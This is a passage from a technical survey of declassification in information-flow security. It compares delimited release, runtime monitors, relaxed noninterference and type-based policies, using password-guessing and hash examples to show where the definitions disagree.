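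Naumann (2026), in *Assuming You Knew*, also uses annotations in the code at the point of release. Each one specifies what the observer may learn there, in the form "both runs agree on the value of r", and can be conditional. For example, a program for a survey on a sensitive subject tosses a coin for each respondent and publishes either the true answer or a random one. The annotation allows the observer to learn the true answer only if the coin chose it. Naumann proves that a program respects its annotations if it meets a condition that a programmer can establish step by step, or that software can check while the program runs.

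The proof corrects an earlier one. Chudnov and Naumann published the framework in 2018 and announced a significant flaw in its proof at the conference where they presented it. For the new version, Naumann used an AI coding agent, Claude Code, to put the corrected definitions and arguments into a form that Rocq, a proof assistant, can check mechanically. This confirmed the correction in outline and exposed further mistakes in its details. Because Rocq checks each step, the proof does not depend on trusting the agent, but people still have to read the definitions and decide whether they capture the intended policy.

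Under that reading, if an annotation inside the loop lets the observer learn whether `h >= k`, it refers to the current balance and price. It therefore permits each comparison in turn, and thus the whole attack. The 2018 paper included a way to tie an annotation to a particular input value, such as the original balance. The 2026 formalisation omits this for brevity, though a programmer can get a similar effect by saving the original balance in an extra variable.

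*Sound Enforcement of Dynamic Release Information Flow Policy* (2026) presents a type system, with a soundness proof, for programs in which the set of public variables changes during a run. The usual soundness proof shows that two runs agree on the public variables from beginning to end. It fails when the set changes, so the paper develops a different proof technique. The paper is more about when data may be released than about what an escape hatch may reveal.

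### Checking a program while it runs

All the methods so far need the program's code in advance, apart from Naumann's condition, which software can also check during a run. But languages such as JavaScript let a program construct new code as text and execute it with a command called `eval`, so some of the code may not exist until the program runs. Askarov and Sabelfeld found `eval` in nearly a quarter of the pages with embedded JavaScript that Google's code search had indexed at the time. In the paper that gave the salary-swapping example, they describe two monitors, which run alongside the program and can stop it before any step.

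The value monitor saves a copy of the starting memory. When the program reaches `declassify(e)`, the monitor computes e in both the current memory and the saved copy and allows the release only if the results match. The update monitor applies the type system's rule during the run. It records which variables the program has changed and blocks any release whose hatch uses one of them. Both monitors also stop the program from passing secrets to low variables by other routes.

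New input counts as starting data. When the program reads a value into a variable, the value monitor writes that value into the saved copy, and the update monitor usually takes the variable off its list. The auction service described earlier passes both monitors because in each round it reads the latest bid and the user's current maximum before it releases the result of comparing them.

The two monitors treat the example programs differently. The wallet entries are for a version of the program that stores the result of each test in a low variable before branching on it, as the monitors' language requires.

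| Program | Delimited release | Type system | Value monitor | Update monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet | accepts | accepts | lets it run | lets it run |
| Wallet loop, starting price 10 | rejects | rejects | stops most runs partway | stops at the first test |
| Replace h with its parity, release h | accepts | rejects | lets it run only if h starts at 0 or 1 | stops |
| Swap two salaries, release the average | accepts | rejects | lets it run | stops |
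| Add 1 to every salary, release the average | accepts | rejects | stops | stops |

The value monitor tests whether the new average equals the old one, so it stops the program that adds 1 to every salary, even though both averages reveal the same information.

The wallet loop exposes a weakness in the value monitor. With a balance of 13 and a price of 10, the hatch is true at the start. The tests at prices 8 and 4 are also true, so l reaches 12. The test at price 2 is false, so the monitor stops the program. An observer who sees l reach 12 and then nothing more can infer that the balance is 12 or 13, although the policy allowed them to learn only that it was at least 10. The stopping point and the values released before it divide the sixteen possible balances into nine groups, while the hatch permits only two.

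Askarov and Sabelfeld accept leaks of this kind in the value monitor, which enforces a loose definition that doesn't count what the observer learns from seeing another output appear. The leak also grows slowly, because each test has only one answer that lets the run continue. For a 32-bit balance, the loop has at most 65 possible outcomes, so it leaks at most about 6 bits, while an unmonitored loop would release all 32.

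The update monitor avoids the leak by stopping every run of the loop at its first test, whatever the balance. So that secrets never influence whether it stops, the monitor also scans both branches before the program branches on secret data, and stops the program if either one changes a low variable, contains a loop or uses `eval`. It therefore stops some harmless programs, including one by Askarov and Sabelfeld in which a secret decides whether `eval` reads another secret into a high variable. The value monitor lets that program run.

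Askarov and Sabelfeld implemented both monitors and tried them on small programs. Besides the auction service, both accepted a login routine that allows three attempts and a web page that shows a location on a map. The web page releases the location the user typed, receives new code from the map server and runs it with `eval`. A typical static analysis, which checks code before it runs, would reject such a page. The experiments tested which programs the monitors allow, but not how much the monitors slow them down.

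A type system reports a faulty program before anyone uses it, whereas a shop that relies on a monitor learns of the fault only when a customer's purchase stops halfway.

### Secrets that belong to several people

The wallet has one owner, who can decide alone what to reveal. When two websites combine their users' data, their operators may not trust each other, and each will want a say in what the combination reveals. *Decentralized Delimited Release* (Magazinius, Askarov and Sabelfeld) lets each owner write a separate policy with its own hatches. If any owner's policy treats two starting memories as indistinguishable, the observer must see the same result from both. A fact can therefore come out only if every owner's policy allows it. With a single owner, the definition is the same as delimited release.

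Suppose two owners, p and q, both want to protect the secrets x and y. Owner p has declared the hatch `x + y`, and owner q has declared x and y as separate hatches. One run starts with x = 1 and y = 1, and another starts with x = 0 and y = 2. Owner q's hatches have different initial values in the two runs, but p's hatch is 2 in both, so the results must agree.

| Program | Result when x = 1, y = 1 | Result when x = 0, y = 2 | Verdict |
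|---|---|---|---|
| `z := x + y` | 2 | 2 | no violation |
| `z := x` | 1 | 0 | violates |
| `x := y; z := x + y` | 2 | 4 | violates |

The last program is a laundering attack on the sum, like the one on the average salary. The program that releases the plain sum also passes for every other pair of memories.

To enforce the definition, Magazinius and colleagues use a monitor that resembles the value monitor. It checks that each hatch's current value matches its starting value and that every owner of the data has declared the expression. The second check compares only the text of expressions, so it can block safe releases. If one owner has declared `x` and the other has declared `y`, each has allowed their own secret to be released in full, so publishing `x + y` is safe. The monitor still blocks it because neither owner has declared that exact expression.

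They also built a prototype for a small subset of JavaScript. It rewrites each script before the browser reads it and adds two variables for each original variable, one for its level and one for its starting value. Before an assignment that uses a hatch, the rewritten script compares the hatch's current and starting values and loops forever if they differ.

In one test scenario, two social networks agree to merge a user's contact lists, and both declare the expression that joins lists a and b. If a malicious script puts another secret into b before joining the lists, the joined list no longer matches its starting value, and the script hangs. In the other scenario, a shop gives discounts to people who recommend it to their friends on a social network. The network wants to hide the exact number of friends, so the escape hatch releases only a figure based on the price and a coarse measure of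 that number. A script cannot find the exact number by counting up to it, because the monitor labels the counter as the network's data.

Magazinius and colleagues did not time the prototype, but they cite earlier work in which scripts rewritten in a similar way took 2 to 10 times as long to run. The prototype also covers only part of JavaScript, and the browser will not run any script that the rewriter cannot parse.

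## Password check: relaxed noninterference, and where the two definitions disagree

The hatches in the salary and wallet programs are expressions about the data a program starts with, and a login routine can have such a hatch too. With `password` high and `guess` low, the line `ok := declassify(password = guess, low)` satisfies delimited release, because two runs with the same `guess` and the same value of `password = guess` end with the same `ok`. But a bank that holds a customer's PIN wants a more general rule, that programs may compare the PIN with whatever someone types, at any time, and may do nothing else with it.

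A language designer could build the comparison into the language. Fredrikson's lecture notes, *Relaxing Noninterference*, add an operator `match(guess, pin)`, which tests whether its arguments are equal and gives the result the lower of their two labels. The result is therefore low, so the program can assign it to a low variable. Dennis Volpano and Geoffrey Smith had earlier designed a type system around a similar operator. According to Sabelfeld and Myers, no program that this type system accepts can leak the secret in time polynomial in the secret's length. But Li and Zdancewic (2005), in *Downgrading Policies and Relaxed Noninterference*, point out that the operator enforces only one rule. A designer who wants to permit the release of a number's parity has to start again.

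Li and Zdancewic instead let the programmer write the rule as a function, which they call a downgrading policy, and attach it to the secret.

### Policies as functions

The notation λx. e means the function that takes an input x and returns e, so λx. x mod 4 returns the remainder when x is divided by 4. If a programmer attaches this function to a secret h as a policy, h mod 4 counts as public.

The password policy is:

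λx. λy. x = y

The policy λx. λy. x = y takes x and returns a function that tests whether its argument y equals x. Applied to a password p, it gives λy. p = y, which Li and Zdancewic count as public. A program may pass this function to anyone, and anyone may call it with any public value for y, but they cannot inspect it to read p. The hatch `password = guess` refers to the particular variable `guess`, whereas y in the policy stands for any public value a program supplies.

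Labels replace the security levels high and low. A label is a set of one or more policies, and a program may release the secret through any of them. For example, if a PIN is labelled {λx. λy. x = y, λx. x mod 2}, a program may compare it with public values and reveal whether it is odd. In an extended version of the system, a policy can involve other secrets, so a program may be allowed to release the sum of several secrets but not the secrets themselves.

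### What a label implies

Suppose h has the label {λx. x mod 4}. Since h mod 4 is public, so is anything a program computes from it, such as whether it equals 0. The label therefore implies many more policies than it lists. Write m ∘ n for the function that applies n first and then m. Li and Zdancewic define the set of all policies that a label l implies as:

S(l) = { n′ : n′ ≡ m ∘ n for some n in l and some function m }

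The sign ≡ means that a fixed list of rewriting rules can turn one program into the other, and the choice of rules matters a great deal.

These sets order the labels. Label l₁ is at or below l₂ when S(l₂) is a subset of S(l₁), which means l₂ permits only what l₁ permits. A program may always move data from a lower label to a higher one, because the move adds no permissions. If the two branches of a conditional return values with different labels, the result gets a label at or above both, which permits only what both permit.

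The constant function λx. c, which returns c whatever its input, is at the top of the order. Every label implies it, since a program can apply any policy and ignore the result. *Toward Specifying and Validating Cross-Domain Policies* (Hicks, Swamy and Tsang, 2007) compares it to a password checker that always answers no. The identity function λx. x, which returns the secret itself, is at the bottom. It implies every other policy, because applying a policy n to the secret is the same as releasing the secret and then applying n. High and low from the earlier sections are therefore the two ends of this order, and λx. x mod 4 and the password policy lie between them. Neither of those two policies implies the other under Li and Zdancewic's rules.

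### How a label changes as a program computes

Li and Zdancewic's main example is a secret that programs may release only by comparing the lowest 64 bits of its hash with public data. A hash function turns any input into a scrambled number of fixed size. The policy is:

λx. λy. (hash(x) mod 2⁶⁴) = y

The program, with its variables renamed, is:

```
digest := hash(secret);
short := digest mod 2^64;
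if short = input then output := 1 else output := 0;
rest := digest mod 3
```

Each step carries out one part of the policy, and the label of the result is the part that remains.

| Value | Policy that remains | What a program may still do |
|---|---|---|
| `secret` | λx. λy. (hash(x) mod 2⁶⁴) = y | hash it, keep 64 bits, compare |
| `digest` | λx. λy. (x mod 2⁶⁴) = y | keep 64 bits, compare |
| `short` | λx. λy. x = y | compare |
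| `short = input` | λx. x | anything, since it is public |
| `rest` | λx. c | compute with it, but never release it |

The variable `digest` can't keep the label of `secret`, because that label would let a program hash the digest again and compare the result, which the original policy doesn't permit. The last line of the program assigns `digest mod 3` to `rest`. No further computation on that value completes the policy, so `rest` gets the highest label. The program is still acceptable because it never outputs `rest`.

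Data with label l₁ may take label l₂ after a computation a if, for every policy n₂ that l₂ implies, applying a and then n₂ amounts to a policy that l₁ implies. In the second line of the program, a is λx. x mod 2⁶⁴ and n₂ is λx. λy. x = y. Applying a and then n₂ gives λx. λy. (x mod 2⁶⁴) = y, which is the policy on `digest`.

Li and Zdancewic's type system applies this rule at every operator that combines a secret with a public value. To find the policy that remains, it has to search for a function that completes the original policy, which no algorithm can do in every case. They therefore consider only functions no longer than the original policy and reject the program if none fits. They argue that this limit rarely matters because each step usually shortens the policy.

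The type system also labels expressions from the inside out, so it rejects some safe programs. For example, the program `(x + y) * y` does exactly what the policy λx. λp. (x + p) * p permits. But the type system has to label `x + y` before it reaches the multiplication, and no label for the sum can record that the next factor must be the same y. It therefore treats the sum as fully secret and rejects the release. It also requires a variable that changes on each pass of a loop to be either fully public or fully secret, because any label in between would change from one pass to the next.

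### The theorem

Suppose the type system finds that the result of a program e is public. Relaxed noninterference then holds in this form:

e ≡ f (n₁ σ₁) … (nₖ σₖ)

Each σ is a secret input, each n is one of the policies that the programmer attached to that secret, and f is a program that mentions no secrets. It must be possible to rewrite the original program as two parts, one that applies the permitted functions to the secrets and one that receives only the results and does everything else.

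For the hash program, f is λg. if g(input) then 1 else 0, and its argument g is the policy applied to `secret`. If every secret has the highest label, the permitted functions are constants, so the program is equivalent to one that contains no secrets, which is noninterference.

The proof first evaluates the program's function calls, leaving only arithmetic, conditionals and loops, and then uses induction on the typing rules. The rewriting rules can change whether a program finishes, so the theorem, like delimited release, allows a program to leak information by failing to finish.

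Li and Zdancewic describe the theorem as a way to transform a safe program into the form of delimited release, with hatches that match the policies, so you might expect the two definitions to agree on the password check.

### A loop that tries every guess

Suppose the password is a PIN, a whole number from 0 to 9999. This program finds it:

```
guess := 0;
while not declassify(password = guess, low) do
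  guess := guess + 1
```

The loop stops when the guess is right, so the low variable `guess` ends up equal to the password.

Delimited release rejects the program. Suppose `guess` starts at 1234 in two runs, and the password is 5 in one and 6 in the other. The definition evaluates the hatch `password = guess` on the starting data, where it is false in both runs. Since the low inputs and the hatch value are the same, the final values of `guess` must also be the same, but they are 5 and 6. The type system for delimited release also rejects the loop, because the body updates `guess`, which appears in the declassified test.

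Relaxed noninterference accepts the same attack. In Li and Zdancewic's functional language, the loop is:

`(fix r(x) = if password = x then x else r(x + 1)) 0`

Here `fix r(x) = ...` defines a function r that may call itself, and the 0 at the end is the first guess. To show that the program complies, take the comparison out and let f receive it as an input g:

`f = λg. (fix r(x) = if g(x) then x else r(x + 1)) 0`

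This f does not mention the password. Applying it to the policy's result, λy. password = y, replaces g with that function, so the test `g(x)` becomes `(λy. password = y)(x)`, which evaluates to `password = x`. The result is the original loop, so the loop has the form that the theorem requires. Li and Zdancewic present this attack themselves and note that it takes exponentially long to finish.

The two verdicts differ because delimited release fixes the value of `guess` at the start, so the hatch permits only one comparison with the password. In the policy λx. λy. x = y, the second input can be any public value at any time, so the policy permits all 10,000 comparisons.

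A programmer could declare all 10,000 questions as hatches, from `password = 0` to `password = 9999`. Delimited release would then accept the loop, but it would also accept a program that prints the password, because two runs that agree on all 10,000 answers have the same password. Relaxed noninterference accepts the loop and rejects the program that prints the password.

Conversely, delimited release accepts some programs that relaxed noninterference rejects. The program `ok := (password - guess = 0)` gives the same result as the login routine for every password and guess. Delimited release therefore accepts it, with `password = guess` as a hatch declared in a separate interface. Li and Zdancewic's rewriting rules contain no arithmetic, so they cannot turn the subtraction into a comparison, and relaxed noninterference rejects the program.

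| Program | Delimited release, hatch `password = guess` | Relaxed noninterference, policy λx. λy. x = y |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the password with one guess | accepts | accepts |
| Try every guess in a loop | rejects | accepts |
| Subtract the guess and test for 0 | accepts | rejects |
| Print the password | rejects | rejects |

Rejecting the loop is useful when the attacker writes code that runs alongside the password, such as a script on a web page. It helps less against an attacker at a login screen, who can repeat the honest routine with a new guess each time, as the shop could with the wallet program.

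### Why the rewriting rules have to be limited

Li and Zdancewic's rules let you replace a function call with the function's body, with the argument substituted for the parameter, or do the reverse. They also let you replace any part of a program with an equivalent part and move an operation into both branches of a conditional. They do not let you replace a loop with the result of running it to its end.

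Suppose the equivalence rules were as permissive as possible and treated two programs as equivalent whenever they return the same result. The guessing loop and the one-word program `password` both return the password, so they would be equivalent. Since the loop has the required form, the one-word program would comply too. A policy meant to permit only comparisons would then let any program print the password immediately.

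The groups from the first section lead to the same conclusion, because two passwords m and n share a group only if every comparison gives the same answer for both. Comparing each with m gives "yes" for m and "no" for n unless they are equal, so every password is in a group of its own. Sabelfeld and Sands observe that the password policy and the identity function are the same policy if you judge them by results alone. On that reading, relaxed noninterference would be another notation for partitions and could express much the same policies as delimited release.

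The limited rules therefore preserve the difference between slowly finding the password by comparison and quickly printing it, even though the inputs and outputs are the same. This makes relaxed noninterference partly intensional, since whether a program satisfies it depends on how the programmer wrote the program.

Sabelfeld and Sands object that the definition lacks "a clear semantic motivation" for its choice of rules, and that nobody has stated what general guarantee the rules provide. They pass on a suggestion from Peng Li to allow only rewritings that preserve running time, so that an attacker could never extract a secret faster than by calling the policy functions directly. But they note that the published rules do not preserve running time. For example, suppose a program applies λx. x + x 20 times in a row, starting from the result of one comparison, counted as 0 or 1. It makes the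 comparison once and then does 20 additions. The rules allow the comparison to be substituted for x at every stage, which gives an equivalent program that makes 2²⁰ comparisons, or just over a million.

The subtraction program illustrates another of their complaints. They propose, as a sanity check, that replacing code that contains no declassification with code that behaves identically should not change whether a program is secure. Delimited release passes this check and relaxed noninterference fails it. A second check is that a declassification in one place should not hide a leak elsewhere. Delimited release fails this one, as shown earlier by the program that copies a secret after a `declassify` that no run ever reaches. Relaxed noninterference passes because its policies are attached to the secrets and adding an unreachable line of code does not widen them.

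Li and Zdancewic accept that the choice of rules is an open question, but they defend theirs as few and simple enough that their correctness is "almost indubitable". A supplier of untrusted software could send a proof written with these rules along with the program, and the recipient would need only a small proof checker, not a trusted type system. You can also add rules. With the fact that x mod 2 equals (x mod 4) mod 2, a policy that permits x mod 4 also permits parity, and a similar fact about subtraction would make the login routine in the table acceptable. But the rules must not become strong enough to prove that the guessing loop equals the password.

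Their remaining argument is that the theorem makes reviewing easier, because a reviewer can examine what a program's policies leak instead of what the whole program leaks, and policies are usually far shorter. For the password policy, they say that the reasoning behind Volpano and Smith's result shows that any complying program needs exponential expected time to crack the password. Sabelfeld and Sands ask for this kind of guarantee, but it comes from an analysis of one policy, and someone would have to repeat that analysis for the next policy.

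### Policies as types

The order on Li and Zdancewic's labels depends on program equivalence, which is hard to check in practice. Because of this dependence, they also had to exclude recursive policies, such as one that permits a test on the first item of a list and then applies again to the rest of the list. Later researchers replaced the functions in the labels with types, which avoids the search for equivalent programs.

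Cruz, Rezk and colleagues (2017), in *Type Abstraction for Relaxed Noninterference*, give each secret in an object-oriented language two types. One is its ordinary type, such as a text string, and the other lists the operations that may release information about it. If the list contains only `length`, programs may reveal how long the string is. Two policies can be compared by checking whether one type offers at least the operations of another, which compilers already do. The listed operations have to belong to the object, and strings usually have no built-in operation for encryption, so the policy "the encrypted password is public" does not fit.

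Cruz and Tanter (2019), in *Existential Types for Relaxed Noninterference*, remove this limitation by using modules that hide how they represent their data. Their password module offers two operations:

```
userPass   : String -> X
verifyPass : String -> X -> Bool
```

The first takes a user's name and returns the password as a value of type X. The module hides the fact that X is a string, so outside code cannot print the value. Outside code can get information about the password only by passing the value to `verifyPass` with a guess. A refinement lets outside code compute with the secret in other ways, for example by taking its length, but labels the result as fully secret.

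Their security definition requires a program to give equivalent public results for any two versions of the module that are equivalent from outside. Because it covers every possible version, not only the one in use, it separates the loop that tries every guess from the program that prints the password without any rewriting rules. Consider two versions whose `verifyPass` always returns false, one storing the password "a" and the other storing "b". No permitted call can distinguish them. A program that returns the stored password gives "a" in one case and "b" in the other, so it violates the definition. A program that tries every guess gets false each time in both cases, so its results are the same. This holds for every pair of equivalent versions, because their type system accepts the guessing program and they prove that every program it accepts satisfies the definition. Their small language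 has no loops, so the attacker would have to write the guesses out as a long chain of tests.

This partly provides the semantic motivation that Sabelfeld and Sands found missing. A program complies if it would remain secure whatever `verifyPass` did, so it relies only on the answers. The definition still does not limit the number of calls, and it still rejects the subtraction program, which bypasses `verifyPass`.

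Types can also require one release to happen before another. In a longer version of the module, a successful password check returns a token, and only someone with a token can call the operation that fetches the user's salary. The salary is secret, and the only fact the module reveals about it is whether it exceeds $100,000. Cruz and Tanter warn that whoever writes the module remains responsible for its contents. The type system would accept an operation that returns a value of type X as a string, even though that operation would disclose every password.

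*Polymorphic Relaxed Noninterference* (Cruz and Tanter, 2019) adds policies with type variables to the object-oriented version of relaxed noninterference, so that one piece of code can handle secrets with different policies. *Type-based Declassification for Free* (Ngo, Naumann and Rezk, 2019) translates declassification policies into the abstract types of a standard language, so that an ordinary type checker can establish security.

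### What a guess is worth

A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values. If all are equally likely, learning the PIN means learning log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. As with the test for h = 5 in the first section, a right guess reveals everything and a wrong one rules out a single value. On average, a guess reveals:

(1/10,000) · log₂ 10,000 + (9,999/10,000) · log₂ (10,000/9,999) ≈ 0.0013 + 0.0001 ≈ 0.0015 bits

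The one-bit maximum for two groups is almost 700 times this average. The next table shows what happens as the number of different guesses increases.

| Guesses | Chance that one of them is right | Average information, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0015 |
| 3 | 3 in 10,000 | 0.0044 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 2 | 7.1 |
| 10,000 | certain | 13.3 |

At one guess a second, the loop needs at most 10,000 seconds, which is less than three hours. Li and Zdancewic's statement that the attack takes exponentially long refers to how the time grows with password length. A random password of eight printable keyboard characters, of which there are 94, has about 6 × 10¹⁵ possible values. Trying them all at a million guesses a second would take more than 190 years. The policy λx. λy. x = y is the same in both cases, so whether it protects anything depends on the number of possible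 passwords, which the policy does not specify.

Sabelfeld and Myers rely on the same number when they explain why they consider a login routine secure. They argue that an attacker would have to guess the password, and that a guess is unlikely to be right when there are many possible passwords and the attacker knows little in advance. Delimited release requires neither condition, and a four-digit PIN has too few possible values to meet the first.

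The condition on prior knowledge often fails as well. Fredrikson notes that ordinary users tend to choose passwords that are easy to guess. If 5 customers in 100 choose 1234, an attacker who tries 1234 first succeeds on that guess 5% of the time, which is 500 times the rate in the table. Noninterference, delimited release and relaxed noninterference compare possible secrets regardless of how likely each one is, so their verdicts stay the same.

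### Capping the number of guesses

Banks make short PINs workable by limiting the number of attempts, but neither definition can express such a limit. Delimited release restricts what one run reveals but not how many runs there are, and relaxed noninterference does not limit the number of comparisons even within one run. Hicks, Swamy and Tsang make this criticism of relaxed noninterference and two related properties, which specify the conditions under which a variable may leak but not how often.

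A program can enforce the limit itself. *SecLib.Declassification*, a module in Haskell's public package archive, Hackage, represents escape hatches as functions that one part of a program can pass to another. Calling `hatch f` creates a hatch that applies `f` to a secret and releases the result at a lower security level. Calling `ntimes 3` on that hatch returns a new hatch with a counter set to 3. Each time someone uses the new hatch, it subtracts 1 from the counter and releases the result if the counter is above 0. Otherwise, it returns `Nothing`, Haskell's value for a missing result.

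With this cap, the guessing loop gets answers for 0, 1 and 2 and nothing afterwards, so the observer can distinguish only four groups of PINs: {0}, {1}, {2} and the other 9,997.

The cap works only if the programmer chooses the right f, because the hatch releases whatever f returns. If the programmer copies Li and Zdancewic's policy exactly, f takes the PIN p and returns the function λy. p = y. One use of the hatch then gives the attacker a function they can call 10,000 times, while the counter records a single use. For the counter to count guesses, f has to take the PIN and the guess together and return only true or false.

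According to a comment in the module, `ntimes` limits uses "by a single run of the program". The counter is in the program's memory, so restarting the program or calling `ntimes` again on the original hatch resets it. If a login server created a new capped hatch for each connection, an attacker could get three more guesses by reconnecting. The bank therefore has to keep a count for each account in storage that survives a restart, and customer-facing code must never receive the original hatch.

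The same module has the combinators `flock`, which restricts when a hatch can be used by requiring a lock to be open, and `dlm`, which restricts who can use it by requiring code to show a particular authority. Each takes a hatch and returns a restricted one, so a programmer can combine them with the cap, for example to allow three guesses, only during opening hours.

A cap on guesses per account doesn't stop an attacker from spreading guesses across many accounts. Suppose the cap is three guesses and the PINs are random. An attacker who tries three PINs on each of 10,000 accounts stays within the cap but has about a 95% chance of getting into at least one.

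## Hashed and encrypted secrets: declared releases that give away everything

A Unix-style login system stores a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. To check a login, it hashes what the user types and compares the two hashes. The natural policy for such a system allows the hash to be released, since nobody is supposed to be able to recover the password from it.

### Typing a login that stores hashes

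Sabelfeld and Myers write the system as three routines. `pwdImg` is the stored hash, `salt` is a public string that the system keeps for each user, and `||` joins two strings.

```
hash(pwd, salt) = declassify(buildHash(pwd || salt), low)

match(pwdImg, salt, query) = (pwdImg = hash(query, salt))

update(pwdImg, salt, oldPwd, newPwd) =
  if match(pwdImg, salt, oldPwd)
  then pwdImg := hash(newPwd, salt)
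  else skip
```

The result of `hash` is low whether an honest user supplies a high password or an attacker supplies a low guess. The result of `match` is at least as secret as the stored hash, so a login screen can show it to an outsider only if the stored hash is low. With two levels, anyone who may see whether a login succeeded may therefore also read the file of hashes. Later Unix systems moved the hashes to a file that only administrators can read, and typing that arrangement would require another escape hatch around the comparison.

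The type system accepts `update` because it changes only `pwdImg`, which no hatch mentions. `update` is accepted even when an attacker calls it on someone else's account, since the attacker must still supply the right old password.

A public hash weakens the cap on guesses from the previous section. Someone who has the hash and salt of a four-digit PIN can hash all 10,000 possible PINs on their own computer, and the bank never sees a failed attempt. At a million hashes a second, this takes a hundredth of a second. The salt only forces the attacker to repeat the work for each account, so 10,000 accounts with different salts would take 100 million hashes, or 100 seconds. Without salts, one table of 10,000 hashes would work for every account.

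Sabelfeld and Myers show that their system does stop a laundering attack through `hash`. The attack is the wallet loop with a different test:

`hash(sign(h - k + 1), 0) = hash(1, 0)`

Here `sign` returns 1, 0 or −1 for a positive, zero or negative number. Since h − k + 1 is positive exactly when h ≥ k, the test is equivalent to the one in the wallet loop, and this loop extracts the secret's binary digits in the same way. The type system and delimited release both reject it for the same reason they reject the wallet loop.

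### Releasing f(h), then h

That rejection depends on the hatch having only three possible values. Suppose instead that f is a one-to-one function, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs, and consider this program from Sabelfeld and Sands:

`l := declassify(f(h), low); l := h`

Let the secret h be a digit from 0 to 9, and let the escape hatch f(h) be the last digit of 7h + 3. The digits 0 to 9 map to 3, 0, 7, 4, 1, 8, 5, 2, 9 and 6, with no repeats. Delimited release compares only runs that agree on the hatch, and two runs agree on f(h) only if they have the same h. They then end with the same public value l, so no pair of runs can violate the definition. Delimited release therefore accepts a program that prints h, just as it would if the hatch were h itself.

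The verdict does no harm in this example, because anyone who sees f(h) can look up h in the list. The verdict matters when f is hard to undo. The definition uses f only to test whether two outputs are equal, so the time needed to recover an input from its output doesn't affect the verdict. A policy that releases f(h) permits exactly the same programs as one that releases h, even if undoing f would take centuries.

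Hash functions are not quite one-to-one. Their outputs have a fixed size, so some inputs must collide, meaning that they share a hash. Sabelfeld and Sands adapt the program to allow for this:

```
l := declassify(hash(pwd), low);
if noncolliding(pwd) then l := pwd else skip
```

The test `noncolliding(pwd)` is true when no other password has the same hash as `pwd`. Two runs with the same hash produce the same result. This is immediate if their passwords are also the same. If the passwords differ, they collide, so the test is false in both runs and `l` keeps the shared hash. Delimited release therefore accepts the program.

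For a given salt, the hatch is almost certainly one-to-one on passwords of eight printable characters, assuming the hash behaves like a random function with 128-bit outputs. The 6 × 10¹⁵ passwords form about 1.9 × 10³¹ pairs, and each pair collides with a chance of 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the chance that even one pair collides is about 1 in 18 million.

Encryption under a fixed key has the same problem, because the recipient couldn't decrypt if two messages had the same ciphertext. The result can change if the key is itself a high variable. Take a one-bit message s and a one-bit key k, and let the ciphertext be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A run with s = 0 and k = 1 and a run with s = 1 and k = 0 both release 1, so a program that then prints s violates delimited release. But systems reuse keys, and if a program also releases ciphertexts of known messages under the same key, there may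 soon be only one key that fits them all. The hatches then determine the key and every message, so delimited release permits the program to print them all, even though no computer could work them out from the ciphertexts.

The checking methods from earlier sections give different results for `l := declassify(f(h), low); l := h`. Self-composition accepts the program because it implements the definition exactly. Sabelfeld and Myers's type system rejects it because the last assignment copies a high variable into a low one, so it protects the secret better here than the definition requires. Relaxed noninterference with the policy λx. f(x) also rejects the program, because none of its rewriting rules turns f(h) back into h. It would reject the program even if f only added 3, although anyone could then recover h by subtracting 3, so a reviewer still has to notice that such a policy gives the secret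 away.

### Observers with limited computing power

Laud's *Semantics and Program Analysis of Computationally Secure Information Flow* (2001) traces the difficulty to the observer that these definitions assume. Noninterference gives the observer unlimited time and memory, and models them as an arbitrary function that need not be computable. A one-to-one hash hides nothing from such an observer, so the definitions are right to accept a program that releases f(h) and then h. Cryptography relies on real observers having limited time and memory.

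The usual remedy is to consider only observers who work in polynomial time. For a secret of n bits, such an observer may take at most a fixed power of n steps, such as n² or n³, which is too few to try all 2ⁿ possible values when n is large. Volpano and Smith (2000), in *Verifying secrets and relative secrecy*, use this limit to justify the type system mentioned in the previous section, which lets programs compare a PIN or password with guesses. They also prove that an accepted program has only a negligible chance of leaking a secret that is long and random. However, they found that some concurrent programs whose parts run in step pass the type system and leak the secret in linear time.

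Volpano (2000), in *Secure Introduction of One-way Functions*, extends the approach to hashes. A one-way function f is easy to compute, but a polynomial-time algorithm that receives f(w) for a long random w has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. You might conclude that the output of f is always safe to treat as low. Volpano's counterexample, for a secret h of k bits, is:

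```
l := 0;
mask := 2^(k-1);
while mask != 0 do
  if f(h) = f(h | mask) then l := l | mask else skip;
  mask := mask div 2
```

The expression `h | mask` is h with one bit set to 1. The two hashes agree if that bit was already 1 and almost certainly differ if it was 0. For h = 13, which is 1101 in binary, the hashes agree for masks 8, 4 and 1 but not for 2, so l ends at 13. A 64-bit secret takes 64 tests, and the program never has to invert f.

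If a programmer wraps each hash in this program in `declassify`, the attack satisfies delimited release whenever f is one-to-one, because the hatch f(h) already differs for every value of h. The type system for delimited release still rejects the program, because the loop changes `mask`, which appears in one of the hatches.

Volpano's own type system restricts what a program may hash. The secret `h` is read-only. The expression `f(h)` is low, and so is `f(h) = f(r)`, where `r` is another read-only secret, such as the password a user types. Any other hash is as secret as its input. `h | mask` is high, so its hash is high too, and the program may not assign to `l` in a branch that depends on that hash.

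The guarantee is that an accepted program has no better chance of leaking h in polynomial time than an algorithm has of finding h from f(h). The proof replaces the program with one that produces the same low results at least as often, takes at most one extra step, and can access secrets only through f(h). Since h and r never change during a run, the result of `f(h) = f(r)` doesn't change either, so the replacement can use a single random bit that is true as often as the comparison is. If the original program copied h into l, the replacement would compute h from f(h), inverting f. The program that releases f(h) and then h breaks this guarantee because it prints h in two steps, however hard f is to invert.

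The guarantee concerns the whole secret, and Laud objects that an observer may still learn part of it. Suppose g is one-way, and let f take a secret with two halves, a and b, and output a together with g(b). Recovering the full secret still requires inverting g, so f is also one-way, but its output reveals a, which is half the secret.

Laud's definition is stricter. A secret counts as recoverable if a polynomial-time observer can answer some yes-or-no question about it noticeably better after seeing the public results than anyone could without them. The definition also accounts for how likely each secret is, which delimited release ignores. A four-digit PIN is recoverable from its hash because the observer can hash all 10,000 candidates.

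Laud's definition forbids the Unix policy of releasing password hashes, even when the password is long and random. An observer who sees the hash can always tell whether its first bit is 0, while one who does not see it guesses correctly about half the time. The definition suits encryption, where fresh randomness makes two ciphertexts of the same message differ. Volpano's guarantee permits the Unix policy and tolerates partial leaks.

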